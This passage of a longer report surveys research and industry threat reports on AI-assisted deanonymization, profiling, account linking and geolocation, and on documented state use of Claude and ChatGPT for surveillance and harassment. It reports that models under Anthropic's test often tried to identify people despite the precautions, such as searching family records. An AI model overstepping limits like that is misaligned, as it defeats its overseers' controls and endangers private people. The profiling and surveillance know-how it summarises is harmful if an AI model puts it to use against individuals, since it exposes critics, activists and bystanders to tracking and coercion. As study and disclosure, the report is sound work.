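The 45.1% figure is less exact than it looks. It represents 445 correct matches, and 99% precision allows only four wrong ones, so one or two confident mistakes can shift the threshold substantially. When Lermen and colleagues studied the effect of the collection's size, they reported 33% at the same precision with the same 89,000 accounts. The result at 90% precision is much steadier, with corresponding figures of 54% and 55%.

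The classical method's 0.1% also understates its ability, because here it had to work from 332 attributes, such as programming languages and employers, instead of its usual film ratings. Ko and colleagues gave GPT-5 and the classical method the same task of matching a few slightly altered film ratings to one of 1,000 anonymous Netflix customers. With eight ratings, the classical method was right at least 98% of the time and GPT-5 99%. With only two, the classical method was right 56% to 60% of the time and GPT-5 79%, though Claude 4.5 was right only 53% of the time. Models therefore help most when the clues are few or buried in ordinary prose, and add little when the data is tidy and plentiful.

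People who post a lot are still easier to identify than people who post little. In another test, Lermen and colleagues took 9,781 Reddit users who had posted both in the site's main film forum and in at least one of five smaller ones. They reduced each user's posts to film reviews and had the system match the reviews from the main forum to those from the smaller ones. It matched 2.8% of users at 99% precision and 8.5% at 90%. Nearly half of the users had mentioned only one film in both places. At 90% precision, the system matched 3% of these users and 48% of the 241 users who had mentioned ten or more of the same films.

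Large platforms have far more accounts than any of these tests included. To estimate performance at that scale, Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' histories into an earlier and a later half, with a year's gap between them, and matched the halves in candidate pools of different sizes. Recall fell by a similar amount each time the pool grew tenfold. If that trend continued from 10,000 candidates to a million, the system would find about 35% of users at 90% precision. The same calculation for Hacker News and LinkedIn gives about 45%, with recall falling roughly nine percentage points per tenfold increase.

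Both estimates are rough. The Reddit trend line is based on only three collection sizes, and two halves of one account probably resemble each other more than two separate accounts of the same person do. In both tests, everyone the system looked for was in the collection, which a real searcher could rarely count on. Still, the estimates make it unlikely that a platform's size alone protects people. If recall falls nine points with each tenfold increase in size, a platform would have to be enormous before recall reached zero.

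### Profiles of people without names

*Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces AutoProfiler, a system that reads a pseudonymous account's posts and lists what they reveal about its owner. It divides the work among four copies of a language model. One plans, one collects posts, one infers personal details, and one removes duplicates and contradictions.

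AutoProfiler produced an average of 86 details per person from the accounts of 250 active Reddit users. These included jobs and hometowns, but more than half concerned sensitive matters such as health and family troubles. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 1,000 details by hand and agreed with every one that the system had rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for confidence. About 98% of the details had such a rating.

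The researchers had only the posts as evidence, so they could confirm that an inference was reasonable but not that the poster had told the truth. Scores were lower in a test on 300 invented people, whose details the researchers knew. GPT-4's accuracy in that test ranged from 76% for income to 95% for occupation.

AutoProfiler doesn't search for names, so Du and colleagues tested separately whether its profiles could identify anyone. They compared the ten Reddit user profiles that looked most identifying with LinkedIn. Each profile matched fewer than five people, and one matched a single person by location, occupation, education and gender. The team reports a much higher success rate, 85% to 95%, for verified Twitter accounts, but in that test the model guessing the names was told that the target was a well-known public figure, which greatly reduced the number of possible matches.

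One of their findings is mildly reassuring. Users who wrote about sensitive matters tended to avoid identifying details, while those who were open about their identity revealed fewer sensitive details, so many people seem to manage their pseudonyms with some care. This holds only on average, though. The person the team matched on LinkedIn was an exception, because their profile also mentioned a past family trauma.

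Profiling a Twitter account with GPT-4 cost 59 cents and took about 30 seconds. Du and colleagues estimate that the same work would take a person an hour and cost 50 times as much, or about $30.

### Profiles of people with names

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, studied the opposite situation, in which a stranger already knows someone's name and employer or university and wants to know everything else. They sort what the stranger can learn into three tiers:

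- Direct information, which a page states outright, such as an email address.
- Inferred information, which a single page implies without stating, such as someone's age from the television they watched after school.
- Aggregated information, which appears on no single page.

One volunteer in Chen and colleagues' study had posted about cafés, weekends away and expensive restaurants. By combining the times and places, the agent worked out the volunteer's weekly commute, where the family home was and roughly how wealthy the volunteer was. The volunteer confirmed all of it and was shocked. When the researchers asked 60 other people how invasive each tier felt, the ratings rose from the first tier to the third. Those 60 people disagreed widely about whether looking up public information about a stranger invades that person's privacy.

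The main test covered 30 consenting computer scientists drawn at random from the first authors at a recent conference. The team chose academics because they leave a long and reliable public record, which makes them close to a worst case. Two annotators checked every fact the agent reported. Three doctoral students did the same job by hand for comparison.

The students found an average of 15 facts per person in 18 minutes, all of them correct. The agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, found an average of 96, of which about 89 (93%) were correct. It cost less than $3 per person, or at most about 3.4 cents per correct fact. At $30 an hour, the students' work would have cost about $9 per person, or 59 cents per fact.

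The comparison favors the agent in some ways. The students stopped after 18 minutes and would presumably have found more in an hour. The annotators also split facts into the smallest units they could check, so a researcher's long list of awards and publications counts as many facts. Achievements and online accounts made up the largest share of what the agent found, and it found almost nothing about health or finances. A stalker may care about only two or three facts, and those could be among the seven the agent got wrong rather than the 89 it got right.

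Chen and colleagues summarize their results as over 90% accuracy within 10 minutes for under $3, but these figures come from different runs. The price is for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which took about 21 minutes per person. GPT-4o took five minutes and was 92% accurate, but it refused 30% of the requests. GPT-4.1 rarely refused and found the most facts, 101 per person, but only 79% of them were correct. All three were still fast and cheap compared with human work.

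A second test used 30 volunteers of varied ages and occupations, who each checked the facts the agent found about them. This is the best evidence of accuracy in any of these studies, because people generally know whether a statement about their own life is true. With GPT-4.1, the agent found 68 facts per person in six minutes, and the volunteers confirmed 92% of them. Many of the volunteers were scholars, so the agent may find less about people with office jobs and no publications.

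Without web search, the models got at most 7% of their facts about the computer scientists right, whereas the open-weight models that Wen and Li tested could name up to 28% of their subjects from memory. The most likely reason is that the first author of one conference paper is much less well known than someone who takes questions from the public. Wen and Li's models were also newer and may have memorized information about more people.

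### What the studies count as success

The scores look comparable because they are all percentages, but they measure different things.

| Test | The agent starts from | Success means | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lermen and colleagues, Hacker News users on the open web | A real account without direct identifiers | One answer, with the right name | The user's own LinkedIn link |
| Lermen and colleagues and Ko and colleagues, scientists | A redacted interview | A name that fits the interview and public evidence | The researchers |
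| Wen and Li, real interviews | A redacted interview | The same name in at least three of four runs | The agent's consistency |
| Wen and Li, synthetic interviews | An invented interview about a real person | The right name anywhere among the guesses | A known identity |
| Du and colleagues, Reddit | A pseudonymous account | A detail that a careful reader would also infer | Two researchers |
| Chen and colleagues | A name and an affiliation | A true statement about the person | Annotators, or the person |

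AutoProfiler's near-perfect score on Reddit doesn't contradict its 76% for inferring the income of invented people, because only the second test compared its answers with the truth. An agent that named 67% of Hacker News users isn't necessarily better than one that named 48% of Wen and Li's interview subjects, because the Hacker News accounts held years of posts and each interview was a single conversation.

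When an agent profiles a named person, a mistake usually adds one false line to a mostly accurate file, but when it identifies the wrong person, the whole file is about somebody else. If someone uses an agent to identify anonymous critics with 90% precision and then to profile each person it names, one file in ten will describe a stranger who wrote none of the posts. Checking the facts in that file will not expose the mistake, because most of them will be true of the stranger.

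## How well models link accounts and locate people

A pursuer who has a person's name and a list of facts about them may still need to find their other accounts and work out where they live. On September 10, 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests the company's models for dangerous abilities, published three tests of these tasks, modeled on intelligence targeting. The team tested four Claude models (Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview) alongside open-weight models from China, chiefly Kimi K3.

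### Linking accounts

For the account-linking test, a model wrote social media posts for invented people in two fictional protest movements, one in Mexico City and one in Kolkata. Their accounts were on WhatsApp, Telegram, Instagram and Facebook. In each of 200 tasks, the model under test had to work out which accounts belonged to the same person and sort the people into targets of interest, associates who might be useful, and bystanders. The tasks had three levels of difficulty, with less evidence linking the accounts in the harder ones.

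Anthropic scored both jobs by F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The F1 score stays close to the lower of precision and recall. An investigator with 90% precision and 36% recall has an ordinary average of 63% but an F1 of only 51%. A model therefore can't score well by linking only the most obvious accounts, or by linking nearly everything with many mistakes.

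Mythos Preview did best at both linking accounts and sorting people. Kimi K3 roughly matched the leading models at linking accounts on the easy and medium tasks, but fell behind on the hard ones, where the invented people covered their tracks better. It sorted people as well as Mythos 5 and Opus 5 did.

Mythos Preview assessed the median task, which contained about 37,000 words, in about 11 minutes. Anthropic estimates that a person would need 2.5 hours to read that much. At those rates, reading 200 files of that length would take a person about 500 hours, or three months of full-time work. The model would assess them in about 37 hours, or less if several copies ran in parallel. Human analysts were not given the tasks, so the test compares the model with people on speed but not on accuracy.

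The invented posts also repeat phrases and sound unnatural, and Anthropic treats the scores as a way to compare models, not as a prediction of how they would perform on real people. The test doesn't require models to collect the posts. Much of what people write on WhatsApp is private, so the setup resembles a security service that already holds people's messages more than a stranger searching the web. Lermen and colleagues' tests on real forum accounts are better evidence of what a stranger could do.

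### Locating photographs

The photograph test used 6,000 pictures from Flickr, each with a precise record of where the photographer stood. Anthropic balanced them across continents and removed those that nobody could place, such as extreme close-ups. The models received only the pictures, with no location data or search tools.

Mythos Preview's median error was 37 kilometers, compared with 181 for Opus 5 and 385 for Kimi K3. The models might have seen some of these pictures in training, but Anthropic found a similar pattern with pictures from after the training data ended.

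Anthropic attributes the Mythos models' lead to better vision and wider knowledge. Mythos 5 correctly located a pub in Cape Town from a picture, but a more famous pub of the same name in New Zealand misled Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5's final answer was Wellington, and Opus 5's was Melbourne.

The company concluded that its best models are approaching superhuman ability at locating outdoor photographs. It had no human results for these photographs, so it used the median error of the top 0.01% of players of GeoGuessr, an online game in which players guess the location of a Google Street View scene. That error, 151 kilometers, comes from Haas, Skreta and colleagues (2023). Their paper, *PIGEON*, describes a program they built to play the game and ran in 458 matches.

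This comparison is loose, with some differences favoring each side. GeoGuessr players can turn around and move down the street, so they get more clues than a single picture provides. But the game gets harder with every round, so the players' errors come from unusually difficult places. Flickr pictures also vary far more than Street View scenes, and some may be easier to locate. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that the models of the time did poorly on generic street-level images but reached 61% accuracy on pictures resembling social media posts.

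Studies that tested people and models on the same kind of scene got opposite results, depending on which people they tested. *GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 42 rounds from GeoGuessr world championship finals. The best of 23 models, Claude Opus 4.8, had an average score equivalent to an error of 207 kilometers, compared with 70 kilometers for the better of the two finalists in each round. When the researchers stopped the model from moving around the scene, its score improved to the equivalent of about 110 kilometers, still behind the finalists. The comparison is uneven because the finalists had one minute and a map, while the model had up to 40 steps and no map. The study did not test the Mythos models.

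For *GeoAgent*, Mukherjee, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) instead recruited six volunteers with beginner or intermediate experience of the game. The volunteers' median error was 996 kilometers. Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, a fast and fairly cheap model, had a median error of 5 kilometers on Street View scenes from the same 100 cities.

Models therefore easily beat casual players, though they still trail finalists in the published comparisons. Most stalkers are probably about as skilled as the volunteers, but they can also use search engines and spend a whole weekend on one picture. None of these studies measured how well a person could do with search engines and that much time.

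### Later tests on ordinary photographs

Bellingcat used its 52 unpublished photographs to test Anthropic's claim. Postma and Ramalho report that several models placed at least ten of them (19%) within one kilometer. This is close to the 24% Anthropic reported for Mythos Preview, although the pictures were different. Claude Opus, Claude Fable and Google's Gemini 4 Argon performed best.

Postma and Ramalho also explain why GeoGuessr's scoring suits a game better than an investigation. A guess 500 meters from the right spot earns about 4,998 of 5,000 points and one five kilometers away earns about 4,983, though the first could be on the right street and the second in the wrong town. They therefore added a score that gives equal credit for each tenfold reduction in distance, whether from 500 kilometers to 50 or from five kilometers to 500 meters.

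Famous landmarks could make such tests too easy, so *Not Where You Think* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) excluded them from a set of 525 ordinary outdoor pictures. It tested two inexpensive models with web search. Gemini 3 Flash placed 26% of the pictures within one kilometer of their true location, and GPT-5 mini placed 17%. The total cost works out to 12 to 18 cents a picture, or about 70 cents for each picture placed within a kilometer.

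Median errors can be misleading when a test is very small. *明查·实验室｜AI地理定位能力已超人类？* (2026), by fact-checkers at the Chinese news outlet The Paper (澎湃新闻), tested models on ten pictures from colleagues' phones. The free version of ChatGPT had a median error of 0.39 kilometers, while DeepSeek's was 420 kilometers. Yet ChatGPT placed seven pictures within 25 kilometers and DeepSeek placed five. With so few pictures, one or two answers can move the median by hundreds of kilometers, and the fact-checkers warn against ranking models by the result. They considered a Los Angeles street with a clear bus stop sign the easiest picture, but Gemini placed it in Japan.

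### Locating people from what they write

Anthropic's last test used GeoText, a collection of American tweets from 2010 with coordinates. The models had to say where each of 1,697 users lived, based on one week of that user's posts. Usernames had been replaced with codes, and the models could search the web. Anthropic defined home as the center of the small area from which the person had tweeted most, which could sometimes be an office or a classroom.

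The median error ranged from 20 kilometers for Mythos Preview to 31 kilometers for Sonnet 5. Always guessing New York City, where many of the users lived, gave a median error of 727 kilometers.

The data had been public for 16 years, so the models might have memorized it. To check, Anthropic gave them only the coded names of 185 users, and no model did better than guessing New York for every user. A monitor also blocked any search that contained a coded name or copied a run of words from a post.

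Location estimates with a median error of 20 kilometers usually identify the city someone lives in, which can help narrow down who a pseudonymous poster is when combined with other traits. They are too imprecise to identify an address, since a circle with a 20-kilometer radius covers about 1,250 square kilometers, more than the land area of New York City.

Some users gave away much more. At least one of the six models reliably placed 135 of them, or 8%, within one kilometer of home. Anthropic read through these cases and sorted them by cause:

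- 95 users (70%) had mentioned something specific, such as a dormitory, a venue, a street or a ZIP code.
- 17 users (13%) had named no such place, but their slang, local radio stations, transit lines or sports teams were enough.
- 23 users (17%) were mostly lucky guesses, in which the model named the center of a city and the user happened to live nearby.

Without the lucky guesses, the share falls to 6.6%. The share also combines the successes of six models, so a person using only one would find fewer users. Most of these users could have protected themselves by not naming places, but the 17 would have had to change how they talked.

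People who attached coordinates to their tweets were not hiding their location, and they may differ from other users in other ways too. *Confounds and Consequences in Geotagged Twitter Data* (2015) warns that such differences can make a method look more or less accurate than it would be for other users. That paper cites a 2012 method with a median error of 120 kilometers across the continental United States, which suggests large progress since. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the studies used different data and defined home differently. For instance, *Exploiting Text and Network Context for Geolocation of Social Media Users* (2015) followed the older practice of treating the location of a user's first tweet as home.

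Anthropic suspects that its precautions limited the models' performance. It thinks they would do better with unrestricted search, permission to identify users and several rounds of building a file on each person, but it is cautious about testing this. The models often tried to identify people despite these precautions. After one user mourned a grandmother and mentioned her surname, both Mythos models searched family records. They found the family's metropolitan area, but their answers were 87 to 95 kilometers from the user's home.

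### How far the ability has spread

The gap between the best model and the others is much wider on photographs than on text.

| Model | Photographs: median error | Photographs: within 1 km | Text: median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 km | 23.7% | 20.1 km |
| Mythos 5 | 47 km | 23.1% | 20.9 km |
| Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% | 21.7 km |
| Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% | 31.3 km |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 385 km | 16.7% | 26.4 km |

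On text, another open-weight model, GLM 5.2, had a median error of 31.0 kilometers, about the same as Sonnet 5. Anthropic takes the close scores to mean that most capable models now have the core ability. The scores could also be close because a week of posts often contains too little information for any model to do better, or because the search restrictions held the strongest models back most. Either way, someone with an open-weight model can already work out roughly where a user who posts a lot lives.

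Mythos Preview, one of the strongest closed models, located about 1,420 of 6,000 photographs to within one kilometer, and the open-weight Kimi K3 located about 1,000. Someone who checked the answers and kept only those within one kilometer would therefore get about 70% as many from Kimi K3. Mythos Preview's lead is larger when measured by median error, which was ten times higher for Kimi K3. Kimi K3 also made large errors more often.

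Web search might further narrow the gap between models on photographs by supplying facts that a weaker model lacks, such as the existence of a pub in Cape Town. Mao and colleagues found that search helped 7 of 13 models on the championship rounds but only 4 on their own set of locations. The open-weight Kimi K2.5 gained the most on the championship rounds. Its score nearly doubled, mainly because it declined to guess far less often. Across the two sets, it gave no answer in 47 of 122 rounds without search and in only 4 with it. Some of the gap between models therefore comes from their willingness to answer rather than from what they can recognize.

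Anthropic competes with the developers of open-weight models, so independent measurements are useful. *Perceive to Hypothesize, Verify to Ground* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several models on 2,524 street pictures from places where people had checked in on an app. The open-weight Qwen3-VL located 27% of them to within 25 kilometers, compared with 39% for GPT-5.5 and 55% for Gemini 3.0 Flash. GeoVista, a specialized Chinese model whose weights are public, according to The Decoder, matched GPT-5.5 at that distance but did much worse within 500 meters. The results of the two closed models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini, differed more than those of GPT-5.5 and Qwen3-VL, so whether a model is open or closed is only a weak guide to how well it locates pictures.

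In 2023 Haas and colleagues withheld the weights of their programs for locating photographs because they feared misuse. The version for ordinary photographs had median errors of 333 and 383 kilometers on two sets of Flickr pictures. Kimi K3, a general-purpose model that anyone can download, now has about the same median error on Flickr pictures, but Anthropic made its test set easier by removing pictures that were hopeless to locate.

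## Documented use for surveillance and harassment

Tests measure what models could do for a pursuer, but the best evidence of actual use comes from threat reports, in which providers describe misuse they found and the accounts they banned. A provider can read a user's requests, the model's answers and any files the user uploads, but it usually has to infer who the user is. A user who claims to work for a government ministry, for example, may be telling the truth, boasting, or trying to get an answer by sounding official. The provider also seldom learns what happened afterward.

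Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) has the most detailed cases. It covers operations that the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, so they can't show how common such misuse is. The people running the surveillance operations used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. None of them used the Mythos models, which did best in the company's targeting tests.

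A model can search the web itself, analyze material the user collected some other way, or write software for the user to run. The table shows what the model did in eleven of Anthropic's cases, who the company believed was responsible, and any confidence level it stated.

| Case | What Claude did | Who was responsible, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Profiles of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora | Helped build a collection tool and ran it | An Iran-linked actor |
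| Dossiers on religious figures in Asia | Analyzed sources the users supplied | A China-based group aligned with the government |
| Recruitment of informants in Syria | Analyzed chats that other software had collected; wrote and translated messages | A China-based actor aligned with the government, probably a contractor (low confidence) |
| Commercial profiling platform | Analyzed posts; wrote posts for fake accounts | A surveillance vendor or someone working for it |
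| Files on European lawmakers | Compiled the files; source of the material unclear | Officials of the United Arab Emirates (high confidence) |
| Profiles of people inside Iran | Analyzed posts and private messages; impersonated an activist | People linked to an Iranian opposition group |
| Chinese "stability maintenance" | Ran collection software; wrote reports | People linked to city police and state security |
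| Chinese public-opinion briefings | Analyzed articles and posts; automated the reports | A contractor for government clients (medium confidence) |
| Iranian security units | Wrote surveillance software; analyzed posts | Paramilitary domestic security bodies (high confidence) |
| Tracking of US naval forces | Collected and analyzed public data; wrote software | An Iran-linked actor |
| Research on directed-energy weapons | Gathered and analyzed public information | A China-based defense intelligence writer |

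### Dossiers and target lists

The Iranian profiling tool comes closest to the agents that researchers have tested. Its owner used Claude to help build an automated system for profiling people from public sources, and then to run it on hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora. The names came from an existing list, so the job resembled Chen and colleagues' test of profiling people by name.

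Anthropic doesn't report what the profiles cost, how accurate they were or what their owner did with them. At the rates Chen and colleagues measured, files on 500 people would cost at most $1,500, while paying students to collect the same number of correct facts by hand would cost about $26,000. A government could easily pay either sum, so it probably gains less from the savings than from not having to find, train and supervise people to do the work.

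The dossiers on religious figures are Anthropic's clearest example of a model doing analysts' work. One operator ran four streams of reporting at once. Claude read sources in several languages and filled in Chinese-language templates covering each person's China-related activities, any scandals, and anything the state could use as leverage. The files recorded birth dates, immigration dates and social media accounts, and the operator collected floor plans of religious buildings. The dossiers covered subjects including Catholic cardinals, the leaders of Taiwan's Presbyterian Church, Tibetan Buddhist groups and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned.

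Anthropic read these templates and files directly. It inferred the link to the Chinese government from the choice of targets and from signs that the users were in China. One user also told Claude they were an information security officer for the state.

The company writes that the unit once had many teams of analysts and now has a single office that produces thousands of investigations a month. It doesn't explain how it knows the unit's former size or what counts as an investigation. Even 2,000 a month would be more than 60 a day, so many are probably short updates. The range of people investigated may matter more than the total. A cardinal would have been prominent enough to justify an analyst's time in any decade, but the operator also profiled private citizens, including an instructor at a college affiliated with Falun Gong.

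Another user compiled personal files on 18 members of the European Parliament and on prominent journalists for a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood. The same user prepared dossiers on United Nations human-rights experts who had criticized the conduct of the United Arab Emirates in Sudan. The user had given Claude a standing file of instructions that stated the campaign's purpose and named senior Emirati officials as the intended readers, though Anthropic can't confirm that any dossier reached them. Without those instructions, the requests for files on lawmakers could have looked ordinary, because lobbyists keep such files too.

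People outside government also compile such files. Anthropic traced one operation to people linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition group. At least four of them worked for its political wing's media outlets. The operators collected material from more than 500 social media channels and profiled people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, politics and arrest history. Anthropic thinks the MEK's leadership probably directed the work but could not verify this.

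The operators also had Claude study about 8,400 posts by a real activist, then chat with his contacts through an account that copied his. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts thought they were talking to him. The operators compiled psychological dossiers on dozens of people from about 52,000 archived messages. They got some of this information by deceiving people, so it is not open-source intelligence. If Iran's security services ever obtained the dossiers, they would have a ready-made list of opponents, so the people in the dossiers could be in danger whatever the group intended.

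Commercial vendors want to sell profiling as a service. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that it believes was run by or for a surveillance company called S2T. The operator gave Claude social media posts in batches of about 25, and Claude estimated each poster's location, demographic group and political leanings, with a confidence rating for each. Claude also wrote posts in four languages for what were probably fake accounts. The operator had more than 255 of these accounts in reserve.

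Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that Anthropic caught this platform before it was operational. Anthropic itself said only that it found the work at the pilot stage and found no evidence that anyone had carried out the later steps described in S2T's sales literature, such as infiltrating private groups, against real targets. The pilot may still have labeled real people's posts.

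That sales literature predates today's agents. Journalists at Forbidden Stories described it in February 2023, after finding a company brochure among leaked Colombian military files. Anthropic says the capabilities it describes closely match what the account was building. This supports OpenAI's view that misusers add AI to existing methods, although Claude could still have made this one easier to carry out.

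### Finding people to recruit

Anthropic describes a China-based operation against Uyghurs in Syria as its most mature surveillance case. The operator was interested in Uyghurs who had joined the new Syrian army. They used software other than Claude to copy messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude then connected accounts across platforms, mapped people's relationships, and picked out those whose money troubles, separation from family or disillusionment might make them easier to recruit. The operator paid particular attention to people with relatives still in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region in China.

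This work closely resembles Anthropic's account-linking test. The operator then contacted people in Syria and offered to pay them for information about the Uyghur units. Claude wrote messages in Syrian Arabic, which the operator couldn't speak, and translated the replies as they came in. The replies are evidence that real conversations took place. Anthropic doesn't report that anyone agreed to inform, and it only suspects that the operator was preparing to hand contacts to an intelligence officer.

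Anthropic thinks, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security rather than a member of the service. It is more confident that the operation was aligned with the Chinese government.

OpenAI's February 2026 threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, describes another apparent recruitment effort that was much less advanced. Users who were probably in China asked ChatGPT about the locations of US federal offices, the distribution of federal staff by state, and individual Americans, including the interests and past interviews of presenters at Voice of America, the US government broadcaster. ChatGPT answered from public sources. The users also had it draft emails inviting state officials and policy analysts to do paid consulting for a company in Hong Kong. They uploaded screenshots of one person's LinkedIn profile and asked for an email that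 drew on it.

OpenAI inferred that the users might be trying to recruit sources, because they used a false company identity and were interested in politics. It could not tell whether they had sent the emails, and it found no evidence of a reply. OpenAI's account gives no indication that ChatGPT uncovered hard-to-find information. ChatGPT mainly helped the users write fluent, personalized emails in English, much as Claude helped the operator in Syria use a dialect he did not know.

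Earlier requests for research on critics produced little. According to Nimmo and colleagues, users with apparent links to the Chinese government asked ChatGPT who funded an X account critical of Beijing and who had organized a petition in Mongolia. The model returned only public information, which answered neither question. These were individual requests to 2025 models, and a stronger agent might do better if the answers were scattered across public pages, but not if the organizers had left no trace online.

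### Routine monitoring

While a dossier covers one person, monitoring systems track many people and produce daily reports. Anthropic found three users doing such work for what Chinese officials call "stability maintenance," the suppression of unrest and dissent. It links them to a city's cyber police, a police academy and a local office of state security.

The cyber police used Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software, to collect online material through a browser, query a government surveillance database, and send daily reports to supervisors. The state security office used a similar system to monitor Chinese dissidents and civil society groups abroad. That system collected material from a fixed list of websites before Claude wrote each report, so it was more like a scripted tool than a research agent. The office also wrote a manual on using AI for this work.

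Claude first refused to help the police academy student, but later wrote guidance that named ten private citizens for "control." Axios explains that control could include coercive questioning or closer monitoring of a person's movements and messages. It is unclear whether any police force acted on the student's list.

Anthropic considers the state security office's questions about events abroad the most serious part of this case. The office asked for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, and for the venues of Uyghur cultural events in Turkey. Organizers normally publicize such details so that people can attend, but the questions are worrying because the office was also profiling activists. Anthropic inferred that the office was scouting the locations for some kind of operation. It doesn't report that anything happened at the events.

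Some of this automation is modest. One system built around Claude took in 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day, scored them for political sensitivity, and rewrote them in official language as public-opinion briefings for government readers. Some of the briefings listed dissidents, students and religious groups as threats. Anthropic has medium confidence that a contractor ran the system and high confidence that two groups of accounts belonged to the same operator.

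A person who spent ten minutes on each of 30 articles would finish in five hours, so the system replaced perhaps one employee's reading, plus the work of translating, formatting and writing. Anthropic says the case involved no new capabilities and stands out for how closely the system's work was integrated into routine government work.

Two Iranian units used Claude more for programming. One used it to build a new interface for a case-management system whose files contain a person's national identity number, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts. The unit also had Claude help analyze 155,216 tweets, from which it named 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. Reading the tweets at ten seconds each would take a person about 430 hours. But software for mapping who interacts with whom existed long before language models, so not all of the time saved can be attributed to Claude.

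This unit, which had offices across the country, also claimed to have monitored and profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. It may have inflated the number to impress its superiors, and Anthropic doesn't say how many of those files involved Claude.

The second unit, in Qom, used Claude to write tools for identifying the people behind phone numbers and messaging accounts. Its main product was a browser extension disguised as a guide to prayer times, which a member of the unit used to collect the identities of social media users in bulk. The accuracy scores from academic tests don't apply here because the extension identified people through covert software, not by reasoning over public posts. Banning the unit's accounts stopped Claude from helping with further development, but a ban cannot delete finished software, as Anthropic also found with a phone-surveillance system in Mali.

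OpenAI's cases mostly involve plans for monitoring systems. Nimmo and colleagues describe one user who wanted promotional material and project plans for a "probe" that would scan six Western social networks for political, ethnic and religious content. The user said it was for a government client. Another user, probably connected to a government body, asked for help with a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn when "high-risk" people connected to Uyghurs traveled. Neither user had ChatGPT do any monitoring, and OpenAI could not verify that a Chinese government body had used either system.

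OpenAI's June threat report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), describes a similar request. The users asked for a concept for a system that would automatically collect "harmful" posts by "key persons," analyze them and send warnings. ChatGPT gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but no ideas for collecting it. OpenAI noticed that the users used terms typical of China's police but could not establish whom they worked for.

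Anthropic's users often got working software, while these users asked mainly for documents. Timing may explain part of the difference, since coding agents improved greatly between 2025 and mid-2026. The difference may also reflect which cases each company chose to publish. Proposals are weak evidence of surveillance because contractors pitch many systems they never sell.

### Military collection

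The naval case is a clear example of aggregation. An Iran-linked user had Claude collect and analyze public data on US naval forces in the region with the help of purpose-built software. The resulting handbooks combined identifiers broadcast by ships and aircraft, searches of commercial satellite images, a list of public websites that revealed naval movements, and a roster of US personnel taken from captions on published military photographs. Sorting hundreds of such captions by ship can begin to show who serves where, even though a single caption reveals very little.

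The user wanted recommendations on which forces to target, and added a list of publicly known software flaws in shipboard equipment. Anthropic observed all this work directly and passed information to government authorities. Anthropic doesn't say whether the handbooks were accurate, whether Iran's military received them or whether anyone used them in an attack. Timing would matter a great deal for a ship's location, since a ship can sail hundreds of kilometers in a day, but less for a crew roster, which stays useful for months.

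The same account worked on surveillance inside Iran. It had Claude design parts of a system that combined license-plate readers with the interception of signals that identify mobile phones. It also analyzed the membership of a private 244-member Telegram group, using an export made that day. Like several of the other cases, this one mixes public sources, private messages and police equipment.

A China-based user, who claimed to edit an internal defense publication and lead a team of three, used Claude to research weapons rather than people. The user asked about a vehicle-mounted microwave weapon for stopping drone swarms, days after its existence became public. Over dozens of sessions, the user drew on more than a dozen open and commercial databases, ranked possible suppliers of a key component by probability, and traced who owned them. One result was a 23-page report for leaders on a foreign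 military's microwave weapons.

This is the Anthropic case that most resembles the skilled OSINT Van Puyvelde and Tabárez Rienzi describe. The user graded sources by credibility and applied formal methods borrowed from Western intelligence agencies. Anthropic took the quality of the work as a sign of state-level training. If that is right, Claude was assisting someone who already had the expertise, so the case is weak evidence of what a beginner could do.

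### Harassment

The fullest account of harassment comes from one ChatGPT user, whom OpenAI connects to Chinese law enforcement. The user asked the model to polish status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations" against critics at home and abroad. The reports described 300 operators in one province, thousands of accounts and more than 100 tactics. OpenAI needed other sources to check whether the reports were true.

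It found public traces that resembled several of the claims:

- The user described a website that exposed sensitive personal information about more than 20 dissidents. OpenAI had already found a site with the same title in 2024 and connected it to a Chinese influence network.
- The user described a false announcement that a dissident had died. Voice of America had reported on fake obituaries and gravestones for him in 2023.
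- The user described fake accounts in the names of leading dissidents. OpenAI found five accounts on Bluesky that appeared to impersonate one man, all created on the same day.

The user also claimed that operators had posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident and had sent forged US court documents to a social network. OpenAI could not confirm either claim. An official who writes status reports has a motive to exaggerate, but the claims that did match other evidence make it hard to dismiss the whole account.

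The evidence about AI's role in these campaigns is more limited. The user had ChatGPT edit reports, and OpenAI found no sign that its models had produced the harassing material. Some of the campaigns date from 2023, well before research agents. The user also mentioned Chinese models, running on the operators' own computers, for monitoring, profiling and translation. If that is accurate, much of the AI work took place where no American provider could have seen it.

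OpenAI judged that one of the newer campaigns, against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, had little impact. The most-viewed meme OpenAI found on one site had 108 views. Audience size is a reasonable measure of propaganda's impact but a poor measure of the harm from exposing someone's personal details, because a single hostile reader can be enough to cause that harm.

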